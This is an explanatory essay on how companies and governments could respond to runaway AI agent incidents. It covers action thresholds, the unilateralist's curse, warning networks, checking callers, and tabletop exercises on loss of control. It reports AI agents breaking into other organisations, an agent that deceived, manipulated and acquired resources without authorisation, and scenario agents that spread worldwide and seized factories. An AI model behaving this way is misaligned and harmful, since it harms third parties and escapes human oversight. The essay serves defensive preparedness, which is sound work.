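Money, contacts and control over a server help only if somebody decides to use them, and in the first hours of an emergency that person will rarely have proof of an attack. Waiting for proof may let the attack finish, but acting on every alarm would cut off many innocent people.

### A threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real. Let *B* be the net benefit of acting if it is real, meaning the harm avoided minus the cost of the action, and let *C* be the cost of acting on a false alarm. On average, acting gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it beats doing nothing when

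*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

| Action | *C* | *B* | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one account | 1 | 50 | 1 ÷ 51, or about 2% |
| Cut off a cloud region | 100 | 500 | 100 ÷ 600, or about 17% |

The numbers are illustrative, and the unit could be anything that fits both columns, such as thousands of dollars. A responder who thinks an alarm has a 10 percent chance of being real should suspend the account, which gains 4.1 on average, but leave the region connected, because cutting it off would lose 40 on average.

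If an action does the same damage whether or not the alarm is true, *B* + *C* is the harm it would prevent, and the threshold is the damage divided by that harm. Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb, which requires the threatened harm to be about as large as the damage from containment, is the special case in which responders are already certain the alarm is true.

### Why small steps come first

Suspending an account requires little evidence because a mistake does little harm. A mistake also does less harm when the step can be undone. For example, a server isolated by mistake can be back online within the hour, whereas deleting a disk may destroy its data permanently.

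Small steps can also produce evidence. Suppose an operator puts *p* at 10 percent and isolates one suspicious server. Within minutes, two others in the same region start the same attack. If this is four times as likely in a real emergency as in a false alarm, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9 and *p* rises to 31 percent. The operator now has a reason to consider cutting off the region.

A small step may also make the large one unnecessary. In the example, cutting off the region prevents harm worth 600. If suspending a few accounts would prevent 400, cutting off the region would prevent only 200 more at a cost of 100, and its threshold would rise from 17 to 50 percent. The formula compares an action only with doing nothing, so responders need to recalculate the threshold after each step.

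### Where the rule misleads

The probability is the hardest number to estimate, because alarming evidence can still be weak. In late July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins at other organisations, involving six runs, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. A detector that caught all six but also flagged 1 percent of the harmless runs would have raised about 1,416 alarms. Only 0.4 percent of them would have been real, well below even the 2 percent threshold. To reach 2 percent, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless run in 470. Cloud customers will have a different base rate, but a single alarm can be weak evidence there too, so an operator should usually look for a second, independent sign before suspending anyone.

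Even if the 2 percent figure is correct, an operator that suspended every account at that level would be wrong about 49 times in 50. One such mistake does little harm, but hundreds would drive away customers and teach people to ignore the operator's warnings, so *C* grows with the number of false alarms.

The benefit also depends on whether the action works. If there is a 50 percent chance that the agents have already moved elsewhere, cutting off the region prevents harm worth 300 on average instead of 600, and the threshold for acting doubles to 33 percent. Attackers can also distort the estimate by forging warnings so that defenders shut down their own services.

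The rule is most dangerous when someone believes the stakes are nearly unlimited. With *B* at a million and *C* at 100, the threshold is 0.01 percent, and a person who feared human extinction could use the same arithmetic to justify wrecking a data centre. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.01 percent chance from a chance of one in a billion. Estimates of *C* for drastic acts also tend to leave out the ways the act could make things worse. It seems wise to use the formula alone only for steps that are easy to reverse, and to require other people's agreement for the rest.

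### One mistaken actor is enough

Other people's agreement matters more when many people could take the same action. Suppose 20 researchers each know about a dangerous flaw, and publishing it now would be a mistake. If each independently has a 5 percent chance of deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Even if all 20 are careful and mean well, the decision effectively falls to whoever is most optimistic about publishing. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

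They suggested that people in this position should pool their evidence or follow a group decision. Someone who can't consult the others should at least ask why none of them has acted on the same information.

Requiring two or three people to agree reduces the problem quickly. In the table, each of the 20 people is assumed to have a 5 percent chance of acting on a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of being convinced by thin evidence of a real emergency.

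| How many must agree | Group acts on a false alarm | Group acts on a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 93% |
| 3 | 8% | 79% |

Requiring a second person to agree before acting removes more than half of the false alarms and loses few real ones. Requiring a third starts to lose noticeably more real ones, and each extra person takes time to reach. The benefit shrinks if everyone has read the same faulty alert, because they will tend to make the same mistake, so the second opinion should come from someone with separate evidence, such as their own server logs.

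The curse is worst for actions that one party can take on everybody's behalf, and publication is the clearest case. In October three separate parties revealed information about the PHP flaws before the fix was out. At least two did so by accident, but the risk of accidental disclosure also rises with the number of people who know a secret, because any one of them can reveal it.

It matters much less for a cloud operator that isolates one of its own machines. If one operator in 20 gets this wrong, one customer loses service for an hour. Operators shouldn't need permission to isolate their own machines, and requiring it would mostly cause delay.

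### When everyone waits

The opposite failure is harder to document, because people seldom report their own failure to act. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published an experiment in which students talking over an intercom heard one of the group apparently have a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening. If five listeners each independently had a 31 percent chance of responding, the chance that at least one did would be 84 percent, so the four extra witnesses would have made the victim no safer.

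Companies have a further reason to wait, because the one that acts bears the losses while others get most of the benefit. In the account suspension example, suppose the cloud company gets only a hundredth of the benefit, or 0.5. If it counts only its own gains and losses, its threshold for acting rises from 2 percent to 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67 percent. Mengesha's proposal that firms forfeit a bond when they fail to act would narrow this gap by making waiting expensive too.

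A simpler remedy is to agree in advance who acts first. The obvious candidate is whoever can stop the harm with the fewest side effects. For an AI agent running on a rented server, that is the company that owns the server. Whoever reports the problem should ask for a named person to take it on. If nobody has done so within half an hour, they should call the next organisation on the list instead of assuming the message got through.

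### Who can call whom

A maintainer in Norway can phone a cloud company in Seattle at midnight, but it is hard to reach someone who can act and has a reason to believe the caller. Several networks exist to solve this problem, though most serve only their own members.

| Network | Who can use it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) | Companies in one industry, such as banking or telecoms | Alerts and contacts among members |
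| FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams | More than 700 teams in over 100 countries | Vetted contacts with known encryption keys |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Private warnings about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities |
| US coordination group, set up in July 2026 | AI developers and providers of essential services | Shared information about software flaws that AI has found |
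| National response teams and the CERT Coordination Center | Anyone | Help in reaching the right company |

The newest industry centre may be the best placed to act. TeleInfoToday reported in June 2026 that American telecoms companies had set up a Communications Cybersecurity ISAC. Its founders include AT&T, Comcast, Lumen, T-Mobile and Verizon, and their chief information security officers sit on its board. These officers can order changes to a network, so an alert to them could lead to action the same night.

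The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in 2025 to share information with one another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are members and also run the three largest clouds, so a warning shared in the forum could in principle reach both the developer of an agent and the owner of the computers it runs on, provided each company's AI staff pass it to their cloud staff. Smaller hosts, code maintainers and victims are not members.

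The United States has planned a centre for AI since July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the National Cyber Director's office were to create it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 an official at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not appear to have opened by early December.

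In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, asks the government to use the existing centres. That would save the years a new body needs to earn its members' trust. But the July attack involved an AI developer, a cloud company, a model host and a software maker, and the existing centres mostly serve single industries. Some have begun working with AI developers. In September the Center for Internet Security (2026) started a pilot with OpenAI and the ISAC for state and local governments, though its purpose is to help those governments use AI for defence.

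The coordination group is the closest existing body to an AI-specific one. It brings together developers, including makers of open models, and providers of essential services such as hospitals, banks and energy networks to share information about flaws and avoid duplicating work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The White House announced it the same week Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems. The group is meant to handle flaws like those in PHP, so a running agent of unknown origin would fall outside its stated task.

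A proposal from August comes closer to addressing that problem. More than 120 technology organisations in an alliance led by the chipmaker Nvidia have drafted plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which would take confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses and promptly notify affected organisations. No single vendor would control the findings. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, quotes a security executive who expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. However, the draft focuses more on shared learning than on emergency response, and Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, notes gaps in the alliance's membership. If an agent's developer were not a member, the exchange could warn victims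 but could not get the agent switched off.

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, recommends that companies build emergency channels into their existing industry associations and extend them to energy, mining and telecoms firms. It also wants companies to agree in advance on "red lines" that would lead them to shut down models or deploy patches together. Platforms already have a joint alert system like this for terrorist videos. Under competition law, it is safer for members of such a network to share the evidence and then decide separately whether to suspend a customer.

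For someone outside all these networks, it is probably best to contact the host of the attacking machine first, then the national response team, then every large AI developer. The person who answers also needs to know what they can switch off. Cibralic and colleagues suggest that smaller companies start with a named executive in charge of AI, an inventory of where they use it and a procedure for overriding it. These would let a hospital with no AI specialists act on a warning at night.

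### Checking the caller

A convincing liar could use an emergency network to shut down a competitor or a hospital. A company can guard against this as it would against a forged police request, by calling the supposed sender back on a number from a directory it compiled before the emergency.

Response teams in FIRST can check digital signatures using keys they exchanged earlier, though an intruder who has taken over the sender's computer may also be able to sign messages. If a request would have wide effects, a second person at a different organisation should confirm it through another channel.

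A caller's identity matters much less when the recipient can check the claim. If a stranger tells a cloud operator that one of its servers is attacking a hospital, the operator can look at its own traffic records, so an anonymous tip is nearly as good as a signed one. But if the caller cites secret intelligence and asks the operator to cut off a whole region, the operator can't verify any of it. Callers will therefore get faster results if they ask for a small step and supply the addresses and times that justify it.

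Responders' usual communication channels may be unsafe, as Hugging Face's internal messaging was in July. They then need clean phones, contact numbers on paper and an agreed place to meet, the same fallbacks a newsroom needs.

Each organisation needs a default plan for the hours when it can't reach anyone it trusts. A sensible one is to isolate its own affected machines, keep the logs, and refuse to lift any restriction until someone confirms in person the instruction to lift it. Wider measures should wait. Waiting could be the wrong choice in the very worst case, but an operator who can't talk to anyone is badly placed to recognise that case.

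### How officials fared in exercises

The Institute for Security and Technology ran an exercise about loss of control on 8 April 2025, during a symposium at Johns Hopkins University in Washington that drew people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. It ran another that June. Its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the April scenario, which began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure followed, and then a hint that China might have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

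Players represented bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They struggled to verify the intelligence, choose a proportionate response and work out what the law allowed. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. The institute lists the questions the teams argued over but doesn't report what they decided, so outsiders can't judge whether those decisions would have contained the crisis. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concluded from the two exercises that there was a real gap in knowledge about what loss of control could lead to. All the roles named in the April account are governments or their agencies, although the crisis began in a company.

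Each of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises lasts two hours and has two turns. Smith and colleagues ran one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", four times over two months from spring 2025. Across the four runs, 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts played the president's most senior security advisers.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, investigators confirm that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread worldwide, and have begun taking over factories.

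What the players wanted to do depended almost entirely on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and get ahead of Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

A government can't easily mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week. Players therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The term is slightly inaccurate, because isolating a data centre that turns out to be clean still hurts its customers. But the idea is useful to private responders, who will often have to act before anyone knows whose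 agents they are facing.

The players' main failure was practical. In every run they wanted to shut down the dangerous machines but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or what to unplug first. In the second turn they wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the coordination everyone was proposing might not be possible.

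Nearly all of the players' plans relied on private companies. They expected to need AI labs to analyse the agents, network owners to report what the agents were doing, and manufacturers, many of them foreign, to switch off robots. But the participants came from government, RAND, universities and other research organisations, so no robot maker was there to say whether it could disable its products remotely, how long that would take, or whether it would agree. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* lists industry leaders among those its wider series of simulations is meant to prepare, so other runs may have included them.

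Players in the two runs that discussed the public's role disagreed about it and did not settle the question. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment that responders needed. Civilians destroying machines on their own would be an extreme case of the unilateralist's curse, because millions of people could act and few would have good evidence about which machines were infected.

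Similar problems appeared in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional state-backed model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safeguards. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. Specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk seemed more useful to the officials than a broad public warning.

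Agreed thresholds work only if different people would read them the same way. The Institute for Security and Technology's 0-to-5 warning scale is an obvious candidate for a shared trigger, and the institute put this summer's incidents at Level 2. But it also found that the agent that tried to get malware into myNetwork had shown three warning signs at once (deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources), which is one of the criteria for Level 4. The institute may have meant that Level 4 requires all its criteria together, but a duty officer could reasonably choose either level. A trigger for emergency action needs simpler wording, such as "an agent is attacking a third party and its operator hasn't answered within 30 minutes".

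Companies have played themselves in at least one series of exercises. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) covered an exercise that CISA held in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records two such exercises, in which industry and international partners looked for better ways to share information. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for voluntarily sharing details of AI incidents. This is useful preparation, but sharing information is only part of what a cloud company or a maintainer would have to do.

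An exercise for private responders could be much smaller than any of these. It would need the actual on-call staff from a cloud company, a code host, an AI developer and a software project, and a scenario in which each group sees only its own logs. Organisers could measure how long responders take to isolate the right server, and how many others they wrongly take offline first. Before paying for even a small exercise, a company could call every number on its emergency contact list at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and count how many reach someone with the authority to act.
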